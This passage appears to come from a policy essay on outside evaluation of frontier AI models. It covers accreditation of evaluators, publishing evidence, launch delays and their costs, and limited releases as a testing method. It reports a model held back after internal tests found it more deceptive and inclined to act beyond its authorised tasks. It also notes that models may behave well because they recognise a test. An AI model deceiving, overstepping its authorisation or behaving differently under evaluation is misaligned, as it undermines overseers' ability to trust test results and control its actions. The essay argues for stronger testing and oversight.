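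Accreditation could make auditors look more capable than the science allows. Cotra thinks outsiders cannot yet cleanly verify companies' claims about loss of control, and would rather have those outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

This is a good reason to accredit evaluators for specific tasks. A body could reasonably certify that a firm knows how to check monitoring records or run a standard cyber test, but nobody could yet design a fair exam of whether a firm can prove that a model has no hidden aims. The body should also admit new organisations with different methods, or the few existing ones could decide who may compete with them.

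Publishing evidence would help with training as well. Cotra wants reports detailed enough for outside scientists to form their own views, and for other companies to copy safety measures that work. Readers could also use such reports to tell which evaluators were competent. METR described its methods in an appendix to its Hugging Face report, though without its prompts or code. Writing such an appendix takes time, but people who have never met the investigators can learn from it. Readers learn less when a developer redacts the most informative evidence.

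### Moving the launch date

Developers choose the deadline, so they can change it. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

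OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after that report. The case shows that a leading company can hold back a model because of test results and still release another within two months. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision. It is unknown whether it would have held the model back after a bad result from an outside evaluator. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

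A delay holds up the developer's sales and leaves customers without a tool that might help them write software or find security flaws. Suppose a three-week delay costs the developer $60 million and its customers another $60 million, and an undiscovered flaw would do $3 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile for society as a whole if it has more than a 4 per cent chance of preventing that harm. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the delay is worthwhile for the developer only if that chance is more than 20 per cent. When the chance is between 4 and 20 per cent, the developer has a financial reason to launch even though society would be better off if it waited.

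The figures are invented, but they show why developers may choose shorter testing windows than the public would want, and competition pushes them further that way. Cotra argues that the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. A common minimum testing period would at least stop developers from gaining an advantage by testing for fewer days.

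A developer loses less from a limited release than from a full delay. It gives the model to a small group of customers, monitors how they use it, and lets evaluators keep working on the same version. If 1,000 people each give the model 50 tasks a day for 20 days, it completes a million real tasks. If monitoring would catch half of all serious failures and finds none, the failure rate is probably below 6 in a million. An evaluator making 20 runs an hour around the clock for the same 20 days could only rule out rates above about 310 in a million. Because the tasks are real, the model is also less likely to have behaved well because it recognised a test.

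The first customers may be more careful than the public, though, and few will be trying to misuse the model. A limited release therefore provides little evidence of whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker. It also exposes early users to whatever the tests missed and gives them an advantage over their competitors. Developers could reduce these problems by publishing how they choose customers, keeping the most dangerous functions disabled at first, and setting a date for deciding whether to expand access.

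Keeping a team of eight for 20 working days instead of five takes 160 person-days instead of 40, so it makes sense to reserve the longer period for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The days should count only from when the evaluators have working access to the launch candidate, because a four-week delay could otherwise still leave only three days for testing. If the developer replaces that version, it should add time.
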